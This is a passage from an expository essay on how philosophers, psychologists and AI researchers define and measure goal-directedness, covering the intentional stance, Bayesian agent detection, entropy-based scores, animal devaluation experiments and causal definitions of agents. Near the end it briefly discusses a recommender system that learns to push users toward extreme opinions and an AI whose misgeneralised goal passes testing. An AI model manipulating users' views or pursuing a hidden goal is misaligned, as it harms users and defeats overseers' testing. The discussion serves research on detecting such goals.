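He makes the point again with a prediction contest between a human observer and the Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every bend and near-collision on the way. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

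Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts a system's behaviour is an objective fact. Dennett allows that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person equally well, in which case there is no further fact about which set the person really has. In a later essay, *Real Patterns* (1991), he tied the idea to compression, arguing that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the data. This suggests making the view precise by comparing how well a system's behaviour fits a description in terms of goals with how well it fits one without them.

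### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make that comparison with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by what it optimises. Let D be the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, and G their probability if it is an agent. Starting from even odds,

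P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + D).

The observer doesn't know in advance which device or agent the system might be, so D and G are weighted averages over many candidates. For each candidate goal, the observer works out which actions would serve it best in each situation. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, then average over values of ε from 0 to 1.

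They tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on their list has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and the direction of their last move, which gives 24 possible contexts. If the triangle has been in a context N times and made a particular move n of those times, the device model gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4) on the next visit. The probability of a move that the triangle makes every time therefore rises from 1/4 to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7.

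The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln D and −ln G. Lower is better, and a gap of 1 means the description with the lower value makes the behaviour about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps round in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
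| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The first number comes from the smallest circle in open space, which uses only four contexts and visits each six times in 24 steps. The probability of making the same move on all six visits to a context is 1/84. The negative logarithm of that is 4.43, so the four contexts total 17.7. The agent description gets 37.48, which is worse than the 34.7 from giving all four moves an equal chance at every step.

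For the trip to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 favours the agent by odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's behaviour, because few simple reactions would lead there at all. For the path along the walls, the published posterior implies a gap of 17.24, whereas the likelihoods give 25.46, but either gap strongly favours the device.

Two of the results show less than they seem to. Someone watching the triangle follow walls might think it wants to avoid them, but no agent on the list has that goal. The test therefore shows only that the triangle isn't heading for a balloon, and an agent missing from the list might still fit. For the random path, a description that gave every move an equal chance would score 138.6, which is better than both of the descriptions tested. The formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device,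 because it assumes that one of those two descriptions is right.

The method ranks the three test cases in an unexpected order, with the trained network as the clearest agent. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For *E. coli*, the device description is probably better. A rule to keep running while the concentration rises is short, and it correctly predicts the longer runs that Brown and Berg saw in evenly mixed liquid. Orseau and colleagues' example of a trained network is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plays at a high level even without looking ahead. Describing it as a device requires a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. If the network's output depends only on the present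 board, it is a reactive system, so on this view a reactive system can have goals.

### A score for the mouse

Other researchers wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is without needing a theory of devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It uses a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent is taken to prefer them. By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions better by assuming it optimises that function than by guessing at random.

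Agents vary in competence, so the measure considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as it can be, which avoids building in further assumptions (entropy is a measure of randomness). For a single decision, such policies have the form

P(action) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. With n actions available, the score is the largest value, over all β, of

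average of ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n).

MacDermott and colleagues work this out for a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse knows which. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes there 80 per cent of the time, and β is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is

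0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess between two options gets ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best-fitting policy predicts it perfectly and gets 0, so the score is 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because half the β then gives the same policy. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the utility function predicts its behavior just as well in reverse, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would fix this. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options (ten choices between two options allow a score of 6.9), so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare.

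They also tried the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal, but only 16.8 with three goal squares and 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. They then let a program search for the utility function that best fitted each policy. The scores stayed between 32 and 36, because even with a bigger target the policy always headed for the nearest squares. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best function, and with one goal square it reached only 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the true reward.

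When the policy made a random move about one time in ten, its score for the true reward fell sharply, to 2.4. This is probably because the measure assumes that agents make mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot, while a policy that sometimes moves at random is just as likely to do so beside the cliff as elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues assume that mistakes are random in this way, so the two methods can give different results for the same agent.

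The two methods also give different results for the thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal's predictions only with a random guess, so a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues compare them with those of a simple mechanical rule, which predicts the thermostat equally well. Their comparison is closer to Dennett's requirement in the lectern example, that attributing a goal should help us predict something we couldn't easily have predicted without it.

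### What the observer has to supply

Both methods require more than observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so someone has to decide whether the thermostat includes the heater, or whether an AI agent includes the program that runs its commands. MacDermott and colleagues need the observer to pick out which variables are decisions and which ones the goal might concern. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough to measure it.

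The observer must also provide a list of candidate goals, and a longer list isn't always better. If the list includes goals about the system's own outputs, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because doing exactly that can be counted as its goal. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. If the list leaves out the system's real goal, even a strongly goal-directed agent gets a low score.

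Even a good list of possible goals may not separate a final goal from a step on the way to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect one thing only through another, its score for the intermediate thing is at least as high as its score for the final one. A mouse that must stand on a certain square to get the cheese will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. This helps an observer, who can find evidence of a system's plan for next week by looking at what it pursues tomorrow.

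Orseau and colleagues' method also needs prior probabilities, and the choice of priors can reverse the result. In one trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for the green one. The device description scored 64.49, and the description of an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the device description won. But when Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description scored 30.30 for the same path and won.

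Trying to avoid such choices by considering every computable device and goal, with a higher prior for shorter descriptions, limits how strongly the evidence can favour "agent". Under this prior, a device n bits long gets a weight of 2^-n. But a general device can contain an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, any agent has an equivalent device that is only c bits longer. The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed about 2^c, however long we watch, and c depends on the programming language. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises slow programs. This may penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they propose increasing the penalty on goals to compensate.

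### The rock, the absent cheese and the black hole

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system actually does. They also object that the method cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. The description of a single choice between two options is already so short that no goal could shorten it.

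The rock can also score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if someone chooses the variables carelessly. Suppose we treat the rock's size as a decision between ten sizes, only one of which fits the pipe. The rock has "chosen" the best of the ten, so it gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.3. Now suppose we watch the same rock in pipes of ten different widths, all equally common. It fits one pipe in ten, as often as a random choice would, and its score falls to 0. So the score can expose this kind of luck, but only if the observations include situations in which the same choice fails. Kenton and colleagues build that requirement into their definition by requiring that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects.

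Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give further cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good a way as any to pursue cheese. They conclude that the behavioural definition, unless properly qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues answers this. If a system's decisions cannot affect anything that the utility function depends on, its score for that function is 0. Every policy then achieves the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is a pure guess, and the score measures how much better than a pure guess the prediction is. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the theorem, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards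 the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because it gives all of them zero goal-directedness towards the cheese.

A hungry mouse searching an empty grid for cheese also scores 0, which is more of a problem because we would want to say that it has a goal, as we did with the cat at the mousehole. We can again fix this by looking at more situations. If there is cheese on half the days and the mouse always goes to it, its score over all the days is half of 0.69, or about 0.35. Dennett would presumably say that the mouse has the same desire every day, and a false belief on the days without cheese.

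In the black hole case, the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem applies depends on how one formalises the situation and what counts as affecting the outcome. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse is in the hole, every policy achieves the same result, so the reasoning behind the theorem covers the case and the score is 0. If the observer also records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for falling in from the left. The observer has to decide whether that is a sensible goal to consider.

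Their other objections are harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it is unclear whether it would still want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Goals that predict the same action in every situation observed get the same score, and there is no obvious limit to the number of such near-duplicates. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese, where what each should do depends on what the other will do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

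### Does it matter who is looking?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think measurements of it reflect how well a system fits a modelling framework, not an underlying property of the system. They prefer to study how AI agents behave in realistic simulations. They don't expect examining a system's internals to help much, partly because they failed to read goals from the raw weights of small networks.

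Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their definition relative and their probability subjective. But two observers who agree on the boundary, the candidates and the prior must get the same answer from the same behaviour, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference must agree on a car's speed. Similarly, Kenton's group grants in a summary also titled *Discovering Agents* that, under the causal alternative, what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller has chosen.

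This dependence seems acceptable, and for Dennett's purposes it may even be the point. It makes little sense to ask whether goals help predict a system without specifying what we want to predict and what else we know. For example, a child testing the thermostat with a candle needs to think about its goal to predict what it will do, while an engineer with a circuit diagram can work that out from the wiring.

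Dependence on the situations observed is a more serious problem for AI safety, as a comment on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. People worry that an AI system will do something new and disastrous because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal means only that goals have reliably predicted the system's behaviour, all the evidence comes from situations in which nothing disastrous happened, and we still need a reason to expect the predictions to hold elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the same limit in their own measure, which may give a high score to a false goal that is correlated with the true one during testing. The network trained in corridors would score as high for heading to green doors as for heading to the ends of corridors, until it was tested in a corridor with a green door halfway along.

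## The view that a system must act because of what its actions bring about

Scores for goal-directedness depend on what a system did in the situations where someone observed it. Some psychologists and AI researchers use a different test, which involves intervening. They hold that a goal-directed system acts as it does because of what its actions bring about, so it would act differently if they had different effects or if it no longer wanted the outcome. An experimenter can make either change and see whether the system behaves differently. Someone walking to a shop for milk passes this test, because they would have stayed at home if they had heard that the shop was shut or found a full bottle in the fridge.

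### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food may be pressing in order to get the food, or past rewards may only have strengthened a tendency to press whenever a lever is nearby. In the second case, food explains how the rat came to press but plays no part in why it presses now. Both explanations predict the same pressing, so watching the rat for longer won't show which is right.

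Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts because of what its actions bring about. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether they pressed or not. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by following that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats got the lever back, the first group pressed less than the control group.

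Both groups had become averse to something they had eaten, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A bare tendency to press contains no information about the food, so an aversion to the food would not weaken it.

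Later experiments showed that a rat may not know it has gone off a food. Balleine and Dickinson had found that after a single bout of illness, rats pressed a lever less only if they tasted the sugar again before the test, while Robert Rescorla found a drop without a second taste. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats became ill straight after drinking it and others six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, the rats that had become ill at once did the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. In another experiment, all the rats became ill at once, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it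 again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

A rat can keep taking the first step towards a drink that it would dislike, but this does not show that the step has no goal. A person who orders a dish without knowing that the chef has changed the recipe still has a goal. Continuing to act the same way is evidence against a goal only if the system has had a chance to find out what changed.

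### Breaking the link

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the reward as it was and changes what the action does. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, ran it with people, who could press a key once a second while a shape was on the screen. During training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing earned them with probability 0.9. The usual measure is

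ΔP = P(reward after pressing) − P(reward without pressing),

which fell from 0.6 to −0.3. In ten seconds of the test, someone who never pressed could expect nine rewards and someone who pressed every time could expect six.

In the first experiment, 50 people pressed in 90 per cent of the available seconds when training on the most practised shape, and in 38 per cent during the test. They had clearly noticed that pressing no longer helped, though individuals differed widely. One possible reason for these differences is that a person who presses every second is rewarded six times in ten both before and after the change, and can discover the change only by sometimes not pressing.

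The two tests can give different results for the same animal. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to the hippocampal region made rats insensitive to a changed contingency, although they still responded to devaluation. Acting because of what one's actions bring about therefore seems to involve at least two abilities, tracking what an action does and tracking what its result is worth.

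### From goal to habit

According to the standard account, long training turns goal-directed lever pressing into a habit. After moderate training, rats press less for a food that has lost its value, but after extensive training they keep pressing. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces the data from one study in which animals earned either 120 or 360 rewards before devaluation, and the amount of training determined how much devaluation affected their first presses in the test. Psychologists explain the habit as a direct association between stimulus and response, so the lever triggers pressing regardless of the food's value.

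*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had become ill after eating sugar pellets. They ate fewer pellets than before, but when the lever delivered nothing, they pressed it as often as healthy rats did. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the healthy rats. They could learn from getting the pellets, but disliking them was not enough to change how often they pressed.

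In a later paper, Dickinson argued that practice has this effect because a well-trained rat presses at such a steady rate that it no longer experiences how the food varies with its pressing. On his account, the amount of training does not matter in itself. In support, he reported that even short training favours habits if the rate of reward is only weakly correlated with the rate of pressing. The same movement can then be goal-directed in one rat and a habit in another, and nobody could tell which by watching them press.

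The effect of long training is less dependable than the standard account suggests, even in rodents. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that many experiments found no habits after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. This fits Dickinson's explanation, since a rat that alternates between two actions keeps experiencing what happens when it isn't performing one of them. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) found that rats responded to devaluation midway through training but not early or late, so insensitivity isn't always a product of practice. And in *The Differential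 Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice kept pressing the lever for a devalued reward after long training, but their licking and checking for food still depended on its value, so a mouse can evidently have a habit and a goal at about the same time.

Results in people have been worse for the standard account. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for either one day or three days to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were sick of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, twice failed to replicate this result. They also failed to find the effect with three other tasks. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal.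 The experimenters then disconnected one electrode while the students watched. More practice did not make the students more likely to press the pedal they no longer needed.

Two more teams repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of training. Many people in both groups barely changed their pressing, and the teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps because they planned to eat it later or thought a higher score would please the experimenter. So the researchers used money instead, and devalued one reward by turning it into a loss. Of the 52 people with three days of training, 40 adjusted strongly, compared with only 31 of the 55 with one day, which is the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Those who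 adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward as more attractive, and a reanalysis of the two snack studies found a similar pattern.

A devaluation test can go wrong, in psychology or elsewhere, when the experimenter is mistaken about what the subject wants. The experimenter will then devalue the wrong thing, see no change, and attribute the behaviour to habit. A positive result is much harder to dismiss, because if behaviour drops when only the value of its outcome has changed, that value must have been one of its causes.

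People may also form habits and then override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite a task in which the same people followed old habits when they had to answer quickly and their current goals when they had longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* did find more habitual errors after long training, using a maze task designed to catch people when they weren't overriding their habits. But Molinero and colleagues trained people four times as much on one shape as on another and found no difference in any of three experiments.

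### The looking-glass experiment

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway where chicks could reach their food only by walking away from it, as Alice must do to reach things in *Through the Looking-Glass*. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved its food cup in the same direction, twice as far. If the cup is 20 centimetres ahead and the chick walks 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moves 10 and is now 25 centimetres ahead. If the chick instead walks 20 centimetres away, the cup follows for 40 and reaches it. For a control group, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so walking towards the food still worked but took longer.

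Hershberger tested 40 hungry chicks, starting when they were a few days old. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. For half the chicks in each condition, only the cup moved, and for the other half, all the visible surroundings moved with it.

| Movement of the cup | Only the cup moved | All the surroundings moved |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | 35% of trials successful | 22% of trials successful |
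| Half as far as the chick | 99% of trials successful | 94% of trials successful |

The chicks in the looking-glass condition chased their food away, some of them so fast that they slipped and fell. Ten days of practice did not correct this. When Hershberger switched the motor off, every group reached the food in at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks were able to walk to a cup and eat.

When only the cup moved, the chicks improved at first because they learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape at the spot where they would meet the cup. They then got worse because they began turning towards the cup too early and chased it away. One chick in the harder condition succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood side-on, sidestepped with its eyes on some tape above the cup, and lowered its head when the tape was straight in front. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup, as the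 other chicks did.

Hershberger took the result as support for Powers's theory that organisms control what they sense. On this reading, the chick aims to see the cup grow larger, and its legs respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it aims to see. The runway reverses the feedback, so every correction increases the error. A supporter of the feedback view can therefore say that the chick has a goal and that the apparatus prevents its movements from achieving it.

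The chicks' walking towards food fails this section's criterion. If they had walked towards the cup because walking brought it closer, they should have stopped once walking moved it away, but most of them didn't in a hundred trials. Still, it would be odd to conclude that they didn't want the food. A chick that had just eaten would presumably have left the cup alone, so its approach would pass a devaluation test. The best description is probably that hunger makes a chick approach food, and that evolution or very early experience, rather than any knowledge of what walking does, determined how it approaches. The sidestepping chick had found another way to get the food, so it comes closer to passing.

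### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues turned the criterion into a definition that applies to any system, living or not. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their main example is again a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, this time on ice. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

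Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds the other 30% of the time. The table shows how these chances change if someone moves the cheese or alters the ice.

| Footing holds | Cheese on the right | Going right succeeds | Going left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
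| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that goes right because of the cheese should switch to going left in the two middle rows. In the last row it should go right again, because the ice will usually carry it to the left, where the cheese is.

Kenton and colleagues express this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Three ordinary variables describe one trial: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable, which describes what determines its value. The mechanism is the 0.75 for the position, the 0.9 for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule, such as "go right", for the choice.

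An experimenter who pushes the mouse to the left after it has chosen changes an ordinary variable in one trial, and the mouse can't respond. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes a mechanism, and a mouse that has had time to learn this can change its decision rule. If moving the cheese changes the rule, the graph gets an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. This arrow runs opposite to the order within a trial, where the choice comes before the cheese, and it represents the choice depending on its consequences.

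The ice also has an arrow to the decision rule, so the mouse might care about its position for its own sake. The experimenter tests this by cutting the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to take account of the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to its goal, the cheese. The decision rule should also stop responding to the cheese if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. Otherwise, it was responding for some reason other than the choice's consequences.

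These steps put the psychologists' tests in a common form. Changing the ice resembles contingency degradation, and changing what the mouse gets out of the cheese would resemble devaluation. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if certain assumptions hold. Some of these are strong, such as the assumption that every agent chooses the best available rule after every change and never switches rules without a reason.

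Kenton and colleagues' standard is more lenient than the psychologists' in one respect. They let the mouse learn over as many trials as it needs, whereas Adams and Dickinson gave their rats no food during the test so that the rats couldn't learn from new results. The rats that kept pressing for spoiled pellets until the pellets arrived had a habit by the psychologists' test, but they would probably count as agents under the causal definition, because their pressing eventually changed in response to what it produced.

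### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. A thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold. The proportional thermostat from the first section has zero error when the room is at 20 degrees and the outside is at 0, so the machine stays off and the room loses 2 degrees an hour through its walls. By the time the room is at 15 degrees, the thermostat is running the machine at a setting that would have heated the room by 4.5 degrees an hour but now cools it by 4.5. The room loses another 1.5 degrees an hour through its walls, so it cools at 6 degrees an hour in total. As with the chick, each correction makes the error worse.

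The thermostat never adapts, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude much the same about most trained networks once training has ended.

On the feedback view, the thermostat itself has a goal, and on the prediction view, it has one if assuming so helps someone predict it. On this third view, the goal-directedness is real, but much of it belongs to the engineers. A single *E. coli* cell seems to be in much the same position. In Brown and Berg's evenly mixed liquid, the cells made longer runs even though these gained them nothing.

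A thermostat adapts to many changes, calling for more heat when someone opens a window, for example. But the open window changes only its input, and the definition requires a change in its rule for turning inputs into outputs. This requirement is a reasonable way to tell a flexible system from a fixed one, though it depends on deciding in advance what belongs to the rule. If a device had a second circuit that detected when heating made the room colder and then reversed the wiring, an engineer could describe it as a thermostat that changes its rule, or as one with a longer rule that never changes.

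### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the variables and say which are mechanisms. Their example is a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three finds that the blueprint is a decision and that correct readings are its goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes the thermometer the goal. None of these models is wrong, because the designer chose the blueprint to get a thermometer and wanted the thermometer to get correct readings. But the goal a modeller finds in the graph depends on which variables were left out.

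The choice can affect judgements about the safety of AI systems. A system that recommends articles might learn to push its users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. An analysis with an ordinary causal graph found that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues added the mechanisms to the graph and found a gap in this analysis. If developers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to articles changes the data, then the predicted clicks, and then the system's recommendations. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, so by their criterion it is influencing people in a goal-directed way. Whether this happens depends on how the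 developers built the user model, which the ordinary graph leaves out.

The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, it treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. Kenton and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

### Degrees of adaptation, and how long to wait

The original definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, because the procedure draws an arrow if the decision rule differs between any two settings of the mechanism. A mouse that adapts to one position of the cheese and ignores a hundred others gets the same arrow as a mouse that always adapts. Real animals usually fall somewhere in between. The rats in devaluation experiments press less but seldom stop altogether, and most of the 36 people who adjusted weakly to losing money did adjust a little.

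In a follow-up post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose grading adaptation instead. They would measure how fast a system adapts, how much performance it loses after a change, and which changes in its environment and goal it can cope with. This scale would put a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human. This seems an improvement, but it gives up the sharp line that made the definition attractive. It also leaves open how to compare a system that adapts quickly to a few changes with one that adapts slowly to many.

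Whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on how long it is given to adapt. Kenton and colleagues measure the decision rule after learning has settled down, which would strictly take infinitely many trials, whereas Hershberger stopped after a hundred. He notes that Powers's theory allows for an organism to reorganise itself, as Ashby's homeostat did, and that the chicks might have done so if they had lived long enough. In the post by MacDermott and colleagues, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time, without any individual animal having to change what it does. The longer the time allowed, the more the experiment tests whatever produces the system, such as a breeding population or a firm that makes thermostats. An experiment to find out what a particular chick or thermostat will do in one afternoon should therefore allow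 only an afternoon for adaptation.

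## The view that goals come from self-maintenance or from selection

If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 15, the thermostat will hold 15 just as steadily. Many philosophers and biologists conclude that the goal belongs to the person who set the dial. They accept that feedback explains how a system reaches a target, but they want to know where the target came from and whether missing it matters to the system.

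This view has two main versions. In the first, a system has goals of its own if it must keep acting to stay in existence. In the second, a system's goals come from its history, since its parts or behaviour are there because of some effect they had in the past. Both versions imply that a bacterium has goals, but they can differ on whether a trained network does.

### Jonas and the torpedo

The philosopher Hans Jonas published his criticism of cybernetics in 1952. Sachs, in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs its main thought experiment. A human pilot steers a torpedo, which is only a tool for the pilot's purpose. An automatic regulator then replaces the pilot and steers the same course. Because the regulator is a machine part like any other, Jonas sees no reason to think that the purpose has passed to it or to the torpedo as a whole. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called this kind of torpedo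 intrinsically purposeful.

Jonas thinks the torpedo lacks need. An organism keeps its form while its matter constantly changes, so it doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter, but it must keep taking in new matter or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". Feedback may help an animal get what it needs, but a feedback loop can run just as well in something that needs nothing.

One weakness of the torpedo argument is that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. If an officer orders a soldier to take a hill, taking it becomes the soldier's goal too. Jonas could answer that the soldier has needs and concerns that give her reasons to obey, whereas the regulator has none.

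Jonas also doubted that science could explain need. He argued that an observer who knew only physics would see atoms coming and going where we see an organism, and that we can recognise the organism because we are alive ourselves. Sachs agrees with Jonas about cybernetics but thinks later biology has answered this second point. Biologists now describe organisms as systems whose parts maintain one another while matter and energy flow through them. If that is right, we can look for need in how a system is organised, without relying on what it feels like to be alive.

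### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this idea into a definition. It starts from a description that most definitions share, in which an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. A norm is a standard by which a system's activity can succeed or fail. The paper derives three conditions from this description.

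The first condition is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can call a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them a unit. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer, and so on forever. Some systems must therefore draw their own boundaries, as a cell does by making its membrane. This argument doesn't show that a system whose boundary comes from outside has no goals, so the other two conditions have to support that conclusion.

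The second condition is that the system is a source of activity. The 1943 paper classed a soaring bird as passive because it doesn't supply its own energy, but Barandiaran and colleagues disagree. A gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind, but it steers with slight movements of its wings, and steering to a target is surely an action. Statistical measures of influence don't identify the source of activity well either, because someone who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone who falls off it, except for a split second at the start.

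Their solution is to ask what changes the conditions under which the system and its environment interact. In simplified form, with S for the state of the system and E for that of the environment,

rate of change of S = F(S, E)

rate of change of E = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S).

The first two lines are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the third, p stands for some of the conditions of their interaction, which the system changes at certain times. The diver changes them by jumping, which replaces solid ground with free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often have to choose which quantities to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables. A thermostat arguably passes this test, because it changes how much heat the heater puts into the room.

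The third condition is that the system regulates its activity by norms of its own. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because it follows no such norm. The table gives some of their judgments, and only the last case meets all three conditions.

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Serves a norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
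| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
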